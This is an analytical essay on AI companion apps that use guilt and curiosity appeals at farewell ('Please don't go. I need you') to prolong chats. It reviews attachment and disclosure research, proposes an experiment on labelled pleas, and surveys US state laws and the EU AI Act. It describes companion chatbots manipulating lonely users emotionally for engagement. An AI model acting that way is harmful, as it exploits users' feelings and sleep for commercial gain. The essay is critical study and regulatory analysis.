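Disclosure matters more under one definition in the entry. In 1994, Hill proposed that an exploitative offer must create or take advantage of a psychological vulnerability that disturbs the other person's ability to reason effectively. If the notice restored Owen's ability to reason, the plea would no longer exploit him in this sense. But the definition seems too narrow, because the captain may have been reasoning very well when he bought the anchor.

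### Vulnerabilities found and created

Hill's definition covers both creating a vulnerability and using one, and the difference matters morally. Suppose one anchor seller comes across a ship in a storm, while another secretly cut the ship's cable the night before. The second seller wrongs the captain even if he charges the usual 100 pounds.

The firm resembles the first seller in that it didn't make Owen lonely. But every guilt appeal that works as intended creates a brief vulnerability. Attachment builds up more slowly. De Freitas distinguishes two systems that psychologists study in close relationships. The attachment system leads people to seek comfort from someone they rely on, and the caregiving system leads them to comfort someone who seems to need it. A companion that listens well engages the attachment system. If it also begs the user to stay, it engages the caregiving system too,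 so a user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and seems to abandon someone in need.

This is a plausible explanation of the interviews in which users felt responsible for their companions, but it needs more evidence. De Freitas supports it mainly with the earlier audit and the experiments with Jessie, in which guilt explained none of the extra time people stayed. De Freitas predicts that pleas will have more effect on more attached users. Researchers could test this by randomly giving some people a more personal companion for several weeks before the first plea.

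*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that a companion's design can deepen attachment. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of a language model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions talked about themselves and expressed feelings and an interest in the relationship. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

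At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the month, people with the warmer versions reported about 6 points more sadness when their conversations ended. This sadness grew over time, especially in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. Addiction researchers describe this pattern as wanting something more while liking it less. About 23% of participants showed it. The researchers estimate that a warmer version produced one additional case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 if the conversations were also about personal and emotional topics.

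These cases are trends in survey answers, so they don't mean that a quarter of the participants were addicted. Attachment was strongest with moderately warm versions, since the warmest one put people off. But because Kirk and colleagues assigned the versions at random, the trial is good evidence that warmth itself made people sadder to stop. At the end, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the chatbot even though it took extra time. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to it only once. So the people who say goodbye may often be the ones who find it hardest to leave, which would make a farewell appeal more effective on them.

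In a longer study, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 existing users of the companion app Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used chatbots more intensively at the start were later more likely to use them for companionship and to confide in them. Heavy use may have deepened their attachment, but the study did not assign participants to use the app more or less, so people with a greater need for company may have been heavier users from the start.

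Making someone attached isn't wrong in itself, since all friends become easier to hurt as they grow closer. But in a friendship both people take that risk, whereas Owen can't hurt Ivy. The firm also has a commercial interest in how much he minds leaving. De Freitas recommends keeping the features that provide reliable comfort and removing those that exploit the wish to care for someone, such as simulated distress at a goodbye. Knox and colleagues describe a gentler ending from the Tamagotchi, the virtual pet of the 1990s, in which some pets grew up, found a partner and left their owners without dying. Ivy could have something pleasant to do when Owen goes to bed, which would also be fiction but would make leaving easier.

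Disclosure at bedtime comes too late for vulnerabilities that develop over months. By the time Owen reads that Ivy's pleas are meant to make him feel guilty, he may already care about her. The firm would have to warn him before the first conversation, and even then he couldn't know how attached he would become.

### The case for the apps

Defenders of companion apps can admit that the apps' pleas work on people's feelings and still have a good case. Adults choose these apps, and some enjoy the drama. People buy tickets to films that make them cry, and the encyclopedia's entry on manipulation suggests that playing on emotions in drama may not be wrong. It also describes the philosopher Sarah Buss's argument that manipulation is often harmless and even valuable, especially in romance, and that a person who values autonomy need not object to it. Someone who wants to feel wanted may prefer a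 companion that protests to one that says "Okay. That's all for now". Critics with busy social lives should also hesitate to tell lonely users that their main source of comfort degrades them.

The comfort seems to be real, at least in the short term. In experiments that De Freitas summarises, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or writing a journal. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up across sessions. In a six-week study, students with a wellness companion became less lonely than students without one. In another experiment, texting every day with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had first met briefly face to face.

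Benefits are harder to find in some of the longer trials. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer versions of the chatbot lifted people's mood slightly more after each conversation than colder ones did, but by the end they had no greater effect on emotional health, loneliness or social connection. People who discussed personal and emotional matters for the month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. Everyone in this comparison used a chatbot, so it doesn't show that they would have been better off without one.

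*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to spend three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games without AI. Chatbot users who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their dealings with other people, but they weren't randomly assigned to see it that way.

In the newest trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the others for one day. A browser extension blocked the main services. Loneliness fell more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, by 0.1 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), a small effect. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also saw more people in person,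 and some participants mentioned asking friends or relatives for help they would otherwise have sought from AI.

The trial is limited as evidence about companions, because productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of participants. Its result is also less certain because participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group. But the trial suggests that time with a chatbot can displace time with people even when users aren't looking for a friend. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that Character.AI users who remained more engaged with chatbots spent less time with other people in person and had slightly lower wellbeing, though unhappy people may have turned to chatbots more.

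None of these studies tested farewell appeals, which would require giving some people a companion that pleads and others the same companion without the pleas. The warm and cold versions in the trial by Kirk and colleagues come closest, but they differed in many other ways. The studies do weaken the claim that the extra minutes are good for the user. If relief doesn't build up from one evening to the next, a longer chat tonight may do little for loneliness next week. The displacement findings are no more conclusive about pleas, because at half past eleven at night the extra minutes mostly displace sleep.

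A two-month trial could settle much of this by measuring loneliness, sleep and time with other people. At the end, participants could choose whether to keep the pleas. If most did, the claim that users enjoy the drama would have real support. So far it has little, since the FOMO appeal in the earlier experiment didn't make continuing the chat seem more enjoyable.

Even if companion apps relieve loneliness for years, that would defend the apps but not the pleas. To judge whether a companion harms someone, Knox and colleagues compare it both with having no companion and with having a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison is the relevant one here, because Flourish shows that a companion can do without the pleas. The anchor seller can't justify charging 5,000 pounds by pointing out that anchors save lives. Likewise, the argument about enjoyment is a good reason to let Nadia create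 Marek, but not to send Owen the same plea.

### Whether openness makes it worse

Allen Wood calls manipulation without deception "more appalling than reassuring," which goes against the idea that honesty improves matters. One practical reason to agree is that telling people the truth may not protect them from guilt, even though it protects them from lies. Open manipulation may also feel worse than deception, because someone who discovers a lie can blame the liar, while Owen watches himself give in to a sentence he knows is false. His experience is close to the degradation Wood describes in his account of exploitation.

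The natural reply is that openness shows respect. A firm that explains its plea treats Owen as entitled to know what it is doing, gives him grounds for complaint, and accepts the risk that he will leave. A firm that sends the same plea without explaining it does none of this, so it would be strange to conclude that the honest firm behaves worse.

It can be appalling, as Wood remarks, that people are so easy to influence even when they know the truth, but it doesn't follow that firms should keep quiet about it. Still, the honest firm isn't fully respectful either. The encyclopedia quotes Claudia Mills, who says that a manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Telling Owen how the firm is influencing him doesn't give him a reason to stay. A firm that is confident the plea will work whatever he knows may even be showing contempt for him. Whether the notice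 is respectful or contemptuous depends partly on what the firm does when Owen objects. The firm takes him seriously if it stops the pleas when he asks.

### Which wrongs remain

Full disclosure removes the deception about who wants Owen to stay and why. It can also prevent a kind of betrayal. According to the encyclopedia, Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of a relationship. If a firm advertises a companion that cares about its user, it breaks those terms by using guilt to keep him awake for profit. A firm that discloses this practice before the first conversation has offered different terms, provided that its advertising doesn't contradict them.

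Disclosure reduces some other wrongs without ending them. Owen can plan around a tactic he knows about, for example by charging his phone in another room, and he can look for an app that doesn't use it. His decision to come back the next day is better informed, so it counts for more as consent. The pressure may also weaken if people resist techniques they recognise, though only experiments can show how much.

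The remaining wrongs depend on what the firm does to its users, not on what they know. Priya still feels guilty for going to bed. The firm still profits from Owen's loneliness on terms he wouldn't have chosen in the afternoon, and any attachment its design has deepened is still there. To address these wrongs, the firm would have to change the companion's behaviour. It could turn the pleas off by default and let people like Nadia turn them on.

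## What happens when people are told how they are being influenced

Whether a notice under Ivy's plea would help Owen get to bed may depend on what the notice discloses. Researchers have studied what happens when people learn that their partner is a machine, that someone is using a known technique on them, or that an adviser profits from their choice. Little of this work involved companion AI, so it is unclear how far the results apply to it.

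### Reminders that the companion is an AI

Some laws now require companion apps to periodically remind users that they aren't talking to a person. In February 2026 Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, criticised these reminders in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. According to UW-Milwaukee's summary, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they argue that the reminders may fail to prevent attachment, may even deepen it, and may distress people who are already isolated. They ran no experiment, and the studies they cite support some of these claims better than others.

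The claim that reminders may fail has the most support, because people who love a chatbot generally know it isn't a person. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, dozens of grieving users contacted a researcher named Banks, who told Scientific American that they understood the chatbot wasn't a real person but felt that "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are". *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) analysed 582 posts about mental health from a Reddit forum for Replika users. Some users felt that Replika had needs of its own that they had to meet. The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "lonely" and "depressed", so they can't be used to estimate how common this feeling is.

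Such studies show that knowledge and attachment can exist together. A reminder may still have an effect, because people can know a fact without having it in mind.

The claim that reminders could deepen attachment assumes that people confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge them or gossip, and that confiding makes people feel closer. Both assumptions have some support. On the first, a participant in the month-long chatbot study *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) said that "certain things are easier to say knowing that it's an AI". In *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*, the legal scholars Frei and Sparzynski (2025) cite research in which knowing that a system was artificial increased trust and self-disclosure, particularly among socially anxious people. On the second, Kirk and colleagues found that people who discussed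 emotional matters with a chatbot came to rely on it more than people who discussed politics, and the gap grew from 7 to 10 percentage points over four weeks.

But the chain concerns what people know, and a reminder gives most companion users no new information. Someone who has confided in Ivy for a year because she is a machine gains no new reason to confide in her by reading the reminder for the hundredth time.

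Students in one experiment felt less close to a conversation partner described as an AI than to one described as human. In the experiment, reported in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), students at German universities exchanged answers to personal questions with an unseen partner for about 15 minutes. The partner's answers came from either a language model or a real person, and the researchers separately varied whether they described the partner as human or as an AI. To compare the effects of these descriptions, they had 334 students rate their closeness to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two increasingly overlapping circles. The average rating was 4.17 among those who thought the partner was human and 3.72 among those who thought it was an AI. Students with an "AI"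 partner also wrote shorter answers, but they still grew closer to it by about one point during the chat, compared with 1.2 points in the other group.

So the label weakened the bond a little but didn't prevent it. This is good evidence about people who would otherwise think Ivy was a woman, but most companion users already know they are talking to an AI. Kleinert and colleagues also gave people the label only once, before a first conversation, and excluded anyone with mental health problems, the group Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about most.

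The claim that reminders cause distress has the least evidence and the highest stakes. Taenyun Kim, a doctoral student who studies chatbots, told The State News' *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026) that a reminder would make him feel "more lonely than before", but this is one person's prediction. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also fear that a reminder could lead a suicidal user to think of dying as a way to join the companion, and they cite the last message of a young person who died. One case can show that a user had such a wish, but not that a reminder would produce or strengthen it. In an interview for Higley's *Ask the expert* (2026), Campos-Castillo asked for research into when to send reminders and how to word them.

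Other experts want more reminders. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, from the research institute Data & Society, recommends replacing one-time notices with regular, accessible ones. A trial would help settle the dispute if it gave reminders to some established users but not others, then compared the two groups' attachment and mood. Until then, the safest course is probably to give a clear notice at the start, answer honestly whenever a user asks, and be cautious about interrupting someone in distress.

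### A companion that revealed its strategy

Yun and colleagues had twenty-two adults chat for a month with Day, a companion they had built. The participants did not know that Day had goals for each conversation. In some conversations it pressed for more depth, and in others it kept changing the subject. Afterwards the researchers showed participants the psychological profile Day had kept on them, its goals for future chats, and its notes on how to talk to them. One note was to respond to a woman's self-mocking jokes with "gentle validation" because she used them to invite support.

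Reactions to this varied widely. One woman concluded that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation". A man was glad the strategy had saved him from talking to "a wet blanket", but he would rather not have known about it, because he would now keep looking for "hooks". Another participant said that nobody needs to understand a vacuum cleaner to use one. Half the group looked back more critically at moments when Day had seemed to be learning about them. Even so, participants still said that Day "wanted depth", and 16 of the 22 still credited it with adapting to them.

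Day had also made something close to a farewell appeal. When the man who disliked hooks tried to close a topic, it answered, "Come on, that's it? I'm invested now..." Yun and colleagues didn't test whether he would have found this easier to resist after the reveal, because they didn't observe participants chatting again, and the study had no comparison group. Its most useful result may be that 12 participants, once they knew about the strategy, wanted a way to control it more than an explanation of it. One wanted to be able to tell Day to "stop digging so deep on days I'm tired".

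### Nudges that people know about

Researchers have tested the effects of disclosing a technique much more thoroughly for nudges, which steer people's choices without banning anything or changing the price. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that nudges such as defaults "typically work best in the dark". If he was right, telling people about a default should weaken its effect.

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You are about to be nudged*, tested this with well-educated Americans whose average age was about 50. (The article gives the number of participants as 758 in one place and 1,027 in another.) Participants filled in a practice advance directive, a document that records which treatments a person wants when close to death. The form came with answers already ticked, which favoured prolonging life for some people, chosen at random, and comfort for others.

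Without a warning, people whose forms had answers favouring comfort already ticked chose comfort for 46.9% of the treatments on average, compared with 30.2% for people whose forms favoured longer life, a gap of 17 percentage points. The gap was 10 points among participants who read beforehand that their form would have answers already ticked and that another group's form had the opposite answers. The warning seems to have removed about two-fifths of the effect, though some of that reduction could be chance. Among people who were told afterwards and chose again on a blank form, the gap was still 11 points.

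*Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants decided how much money to give to climate protection, with an amount already filled in. Some learned that this amount might influence them, some learned its purpose, and some learned both. The prefilled amount raised donations, and none of the notices measurably changed this effect. The main comparisons involved between 210 and 333 people.

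*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025), the largest review so far, combined 117 results from 23 publications. On average, people followed a nudge more when a message explained it, by a medium-sized amount. This may be partly because the explanation is often also a request, as in "We ticked this box to encourage donations." The review found no significant difference when it included only experiments that had a group with no nudge, which allow a proper measure of the nudge's own effect. Openness may also win trust. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) found that people complied more with digital defaults when the people who set the default volunteered the disclosure.

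This literature is narrow. Defaults account for 88% of the results in the review, and all but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory. One exception is a field experiment, *Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away* (2019), in which a message told customers that the shop was trying to help them eat healthily. Customers bought about as much fresh fruit with this message as without it. The message didn't disclose the technique, which was to rearrange the products.

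Even an explicit refusal may give little protection. Gerver, Banerjee and John (2024), in *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*, asked 1,518 British people whether they agreed to be nudged, then made donating to charity the default for all of them. The default worked equally well on those who had said no, even though they knew that someone might try to nudge them.

These results suggest that an influence can still work when its target knows about it, but they are weaker evidence about Ivy. A person who learns that a default is there to promote fruit or charity may well approve and go along with it. Owen has less reason to go along, because he learns that the firm wants to make money by keeping him awake. Defaults also work partly because people can't be bothered to change them, and a notice doesn't change that. A plea works on feelings, which a notice might intensify or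 calm.

### Buttons that shame people for saying no

Confirmshaming resembles the guilt appeal more than a default does. It often labels the button for declining an offer with a confession, such as "No thanks, I don't care about my family's safety".

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested a range of dark patterns on large samples of American adults by offering them a dubious data protection service. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making it laborious to refuse were most effective at getting people to sign up. Loaded language, which includes shaming, worked moderately well. A tactic that people can see may therefore be less effective than one that confuses them, but still worth using. However, the comparison can't isolate the effect of visibility, because the designs differed in many other ways and no participants saw a shaming button with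 an explanation attached.

Many people believe that noticing a manipulative design doesn't stop it from influencing them. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues surveyed 406 people for a 2021 paper whose title begins with a participant's remark, *"I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of It"*. Respondents were generally aware that manipulative designs could influence them, but this awareness did not equip them to resist. Surveys measure resistance poorly, since people may misjudge how they would behave. But people usually overestimate their immunity to advertising, so an admission of weakness deserves some weight.

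### When an honest motive adds pressure

Disclosing a motive can make advice harder to refuse. Suppose a financial adviser recommends a fund and adds, "I should tell you that I get a commission if you buy it." The client now has a good reason to doubt the advice. But she also knows that refusing will cost the adviser money, and that he may take a refusal to mean she thinks he is corrupt. If she is sitting across the desk from him, buying may be easier.

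Sah, Loewenstein and Cain showed in six experiments that disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest could make people *more* likely to follow the advice, even though they trusted it less (*The Burden of Disclosure*, 2013). In the basic set-up, people chose between two lotteries after an adviser recommended the worse one, which paid the adviser if they took it. When this interest was disclosed, people felt obliged to help the adviser. Another pressure was the fear that turning down advice will look like an accusation, which the same researchers later called "insinuation anxiety".

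The experiments also showed that the pressure fell when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, when the adviser didn't know the person had been told, when people could decide in private, and when they could change their minds later.

A companion that admits it wants the user to stay may not have the same effect. Owen can't insult a program that has no feelings, few people feel they owe a software company their evening, and nobody else is watching when he closes the app. But many participants in the Jessie experiment were polite to a chatbot they had known for fifteen minutes, and the Replika users who felt responsible for its needs were already giving in to something like the client's discomfort. If such a user learns that the companion "needs" longer chats to survive commercially, they may feel responsible for that need too.

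Who makes the disclosure could therefore matter as much as what it says. A small line from the firm, "We earn money from longer chats", gives Owen a reason to be suspicious. If Ivy instead says, "I'll be honest, the people who made me only earn money when you stay, and I'd hate to let them down", she discloses the same interest but turns it into another guilt appeal. By the logic of the lottery experiments, the notice would work best if it came from a source other than Ivy, outside the conversation, and before Owen has to answer her. For example, his phone's operating system could show it when he opens the app.

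### Recognising a sales tactic

Research on advertising predicts the opposite. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that people learn over their lives how others try to persuade them, and that recognising a tactic changes what it means to them. A customer might enjoy a shop assistant's compliment until noticing that everyone who tries on a jacket gets one. The customer then sees the compliment as part of a sales pitch and discounts it.

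People may also get angry. Psychologists call the urge to win back a freedom that someone seems to be threatening "reactance", as when a teenager who was about to tidy his room stops because his mother has told him to. A conference poster by Chew (2023) illustrates how reactance can lead people to act. In an experiment with 343 people, those who learned of a default that went against their wishes felt more reactance than people with no default. That reactance seemed to explain why more of them wanted to learn how to record their medical preferences.

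Anger doesn't always make people leave a conversation. The angrier participants in the Jessie experiment wrote more without staying longer, so a firm that counted messages might record their annoyance as engagement. Suspicion did weaken the effect of curiosity in the research by De Freitas and colleagues, but people had become suspicious on their own. A disclosure notice might not make them suspicious, particularly if frankness makes the firm seem trustworthy.

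Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, taught people to spot misleading advertisements that relied on bogus authorities, such as an actor posing as an expert. The training helped, but people resisted most when the researchers had first shown them that they had fallen for such an advertisement themselves. Until then, many seem to have thought the lesson applied only to other people. This favours the personal version of Owen's notice, which tells him he has stayed on eight of the last ten nights, over a general statement that such messages usually work.

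Recognizing the tactic should help people resist the shop assistant's compliment more than it helps them resist guilt, because they can still feel guilty after recognizing it. The FOMO appeal may fall in between. Disclosing that the "one more thing" doesn't exist yet could weaken the appeal, but disclosing only that the message is meant to arouse curiosity leaves the user as curious as before.

### An experiment on the labelled plea

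None of these experiments tested a fully disclosed farewell appeal. De Freitas and colleagues tested appeals without notices, Yun and colleagues explained a companion's strategy without measuring what people did next, and the studies of defaults involved no pleading. An experiment that added a notice to a farewell appeal and measured what people did next would be fairly simple to run.

The experiment should recruit adults who have talked to the same companion for at least a month, since people may not feel guilty about leaving a companion they have no relationship with. In the afternoon, participants would say when they hoped to stop talking to it that night. The researchers would randomly assign them to groups, and each group would see something different when they said goodbye.

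| Group | Companion's reply | Added text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | "Good night, sleep well." | A true but irrelevant line about the app's settings |
| Unlabelled plea | "Please don't go. I need you." | The same irrelevant line |
| Labelled plea | "Please don't go. I need you." | A notice from the firm giving the plea's purpose, technique and likely effect |
| Confessed plea | "Please don't go. I need you." | The same facts, in the companion's own voice |

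The irrelevant line controls for the few seconds it takes to read any extra text. Three further groups would get a FOMO appeal instead of the plea. The main outcome would be how long people stayed after saying goodbye and how far past their intended time they stayed. The researchers would count messages separately, in case people stayed only to complain, and would ask participants the next day whether they remembered the notice. If most had scrolled past it, the result would be weak evidence of how knowing about the tactic affects people.

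The share of the plea's effect that the notice removes is then easy to calculate:

share removed = (unlabelled − labelled) ÷ (unlabelled − plain)

For example, if people stayed 16 seconds after a plain goodbye, 42 after the unlabelled plea and 29 after the labelled one, the notice would have removed 13 of the 26 extra seconds, or half. In the experiment on advance directives, the comparable share was about two-fifths.

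The trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups, each group needs roughly 16 × (*s* ÷ *d*)² people, where *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If *s* were 60 seconds, detecting the plea's 26-second effect would take about 85 people per group. Detecting that a notice had cut this effect by 13 seconds would take about 340 per group. A smaller trial could easily find that the plea works and that the notice makes "no significant difference", even if the notice had halved the effect. Some of the reassuring results about announced nudges may also come from trials that were too small.

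| If people who get the labelled plea ... | ... the likely meaning is |
|---|---|
| leave as soon as after a plain goodbye | The plea worked mainly on people who hadn't stopped to think about it, and a notice gives them back control. |
| stay for a time in between | The notice protects some people, or protects most people a little. |
| stay as long as after the unlabelled plea | People can understand an emotional appeal completely and still give in to it. |
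| stay longer than after the unlabelled plea | The notice adds pressure or wins trust. Ratings of guilt and trust, and the results for the confessed plea, would help to show which. |
| leave sooner but write more | The notice makes them angry, and some of them say so before they go. |

The trial should last several weeks, because people who are startled by the notice at first may no longer register it by the end of the month. Repetition could also weaken the plea if users tire of it.

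Researchers would hesitate to send pleas to lonely people for a month, but excluding lonely people would leave out those for whom the answer matters most. A firm whose companion already pleads could avoid this problem by adding the notice for some users, removing the plea for others, and changing nothing for the rest. Nobody would then come under more pressure than before, except perhaps from the notice itself. The firm could stop the trial early if the notice distressed people or kept them up later.

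## How the law treats emotional pressure that is not hidden

Since 2025, several US states have passed laws on companion AI without waiting for a trial of emotional pleas that are labelled as such. Some provisions require firms to give users a notice, and others forbid companions to use certain techniques. An honest notice can satisfy a disclosure rule, but it doesn't excuse a banned technique unless the ban makes an exception for disclosed use.

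### Laws that require a notice

New York's companion law took effect on November 5, 2025. Its notice rule requires a firm to tell users that they are not communicating with a human (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). The firm must do this at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to Mitrani in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

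California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It requires a notice that a chatbot is an AI only if the chatbot would otherwise mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that if a firm knows a user is a minor, it must also tell them they are talking to an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content.

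Both notice rules cover only the fact that the speaker is an AI. Neither requires a firm to disclose that it earns money from longer chats, that a message is meant to cause guilt, or that such messages usually work. Ivy's firm could send "Please don't go. I need you" to every adult in both states, without the notice that Owen reads beneath it, and still comply. In California, it might not even have to tell Owen that Ivy is an AI, since he already knows.

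### Bans on the plea itself

Washington's governor signed a stricter law on March 24, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires firms to give all users a notice at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that. If a firm knows that a user is a minor, or aims the chatbot at minors, it must give the notice every hour and take reasonable measures to prevent "manipulative engagement techniques".

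One technique on the list closely describes the guilt appeal, in which a chatbot simulates "emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when a user indicates that they want to end a conversation, use the app less or delete their account. Others include prompting a minor to return for companionship, discouraging breaks, and asking for purchases supposedly needed to keep the relationship going. None of them has to be hidden. The notice and the ban are separate duties in the same section, so a firm can't excuse a plea by saying it told the minor that the chatbot is artificial.

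Oregon enacted a similar law a week later, with the same starting date. The Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) forbids a companion chatbot from responding to a minor's goodbye with "unsolicited messages of simulated emotional distress, loneliness or abandonment", or otherwise trying to arouse guilt or sympathy. Its wording on guilt is better than Washington's, which literally covers a chatbot that pretends to feel guilty rather than one that tries to make the user feel guilty. "I need you" probably breaks both laws, because it simulates distress.

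Another part of Oregon's law treats emotional pressure as a form of deception. It restricts statements that "simulate emotional dependence on the user", but only as examples of statements that would lead a reasonable person to think they were talking to a human. A firm could argue that the restriction doesn't apply because its AI label prevents that mistake. The clause on goodbyes has no such condition.

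New York added its own ban on October 28, 2026, also in force from January 1. The law bars companions from using a dozen features it defines as unsafe with anyone under 18, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). One of these features is output framed as the companion's "personal opinions or emotional appeals", whether or not the user prompted it (New York State Senate, *S. 9051-B*, 2026). The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

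The words "prompted or unprompted" matter when users ask for a clingy companion. Suppose a 16-year-old creates a jealous character who begs her to stay. In Oregon, the firm could argue that she had solicited the messages. It couldn't make that argument in New York, or rely on its terms of service, because the law there voids any contract that waives liability.

California has also moved from notices towards bans. On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed Adam's Law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The law keeps the general notice but replaces the earlier rules for minors. Firms must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be capable of emotion, discouraging a child from taking breaks, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. By default, they must also turn off push notifications and limit children to an hour per session and two hours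 a day. The law doesn't mention guilt, but a companion that says "Please don't go. I need you" is discouraging a break and arguably claiming an emotion.

Most of these duties begin on July 1, 2027, but the repeal of the old rules for minors appears to take effect six months earlier. As the text is written, children in California will have less protection from January to June 2027 than they have now.

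Adam's Law also defines a dark pattern as a design with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". This definition doesn't require the design to be hidden, so the legislature has in effect sided with the philosophers who reject the covertness thesis. But the ban on dark patterns applies only to the interfaces for the law's own safety features and controls, such as a parent's settings, and not to what the companion writes.

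### Two gaps in the bans

These laws cover appeals to guilt much better than appeals to curiosity. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" doesn't simulate distress or arouse sympathy, so it seems to fall outside Oregon's clause on goodbyes. It isn't clearly an emotional appeal under New York's law either. Washington's and California's laws are more likely to cover it, because both restrict messages that discourage breaks, but a firm could reply that the line doesn't mention leaving or staying. Legislators have mostly banned the tactics that people find offensive, but it is unclear whether their laws cover the curiosity tactic, which kept people longest in the Jessie experiment.

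The other gap is in the protection of adults. Washington requires that they be told the companion is artificial and forbids the companion to contradict this notice, for example by claiming to be human. That would help a user whose companion insists that it really exists, but an ordinary plea doesn't contradict the notice. Oregon requires a notice for adults only if they might otherwise mistake the companion for a person.

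Bans meant to protect children may also benefit some adults. In California, a firm that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply the protections for children to everyone. New York allows the restricted features only for users the firm has verified are adults. If checking ages costs more than removing the pleas, a firm might remove them for everyone.

The definitions also determine which chatbots the laws cover. Oregon's law applies to systems that their makers designed to simulate a relationship, and that ask unprompted questions about emotional topics. California's and Washington's laws apply to chatbots that can sustain a relationship, so they probably cover some general-purpose assistants. New York's ban covers nearly any generative chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. The broader definitions fit how people use these products, since many people treat a general-purpose assistant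 as a companion.

### The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act protects adults as well as children. Article 5 bans certain uses of AI outright, and these bans have applied since February 2025. A firm that breaks them can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a), which deals with manipulation, applies only if all of the following are true:

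1. The AI system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. The aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, the person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The phrase "informed decision" gives Ivy's firm its best defence, because Owen was very well informed about the plea. But Recital 29, part of the Act's introductory text, says manipulative techniques include those that people are aware of but are "not able to control or resist". A recital can't create a ban by itself, but courts use recitals to interpret the articles that follow. If awareness were always enough to make a decision informed, this part of Recital 29 would have almost no purpose. The better reading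 is that a person can know all the facts and still lack the *ability* to base a decision on them.

The EU's definition of manipulation doesn't require it to be hidden, but sets a demanding test instead. Owen would have to be unable to resist Ivy's plea, and most people probably could resist it. He might meet the test if he had tried for weeks to get to bed on time and failed whenever Ivy begged.

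The requirement of significant harm is an even bigger obstacle. Losing twenty minutes of sleep or feeling a pang of guilt is not significant harm. Recital 29 mentions harms that accumulate over time, so a regulator could add up months of lost sleep or growing dependence. It would need evidence that the pleas caused the harm, which nobody has yet collected. The firm needn't have intended the harm, which matters if a model learned to plead during training.

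### Does loneliness count as a vulnerability?

Article 5(1)(b) looks more promising. It bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities in a way that materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It does not mention manipulation or informed decisions, so a firm could break it while being completely open.

The vulnerability must, however, be due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". Recital 29 gives extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples of such a situation. In its guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission excludes loneliness because anyone may experience it, but adds that exploiting loneliness may still fall under Article 5(1)(a). Living alone with no friends is arguably a social situation in the ordinary sense, and the guidelines don't bind the courts.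 But regulators are likely to follow them.

The law may still protect a lonely person for another reason. It covers children because of their age, and older people if their age makes them easier to exploit. It may also cover disability in someone whose isolation comes with a long-term mental illness. Owen is a healthy adult who lives alone, so it probably doesn't cover him, even though the plea exploits his loneliness.

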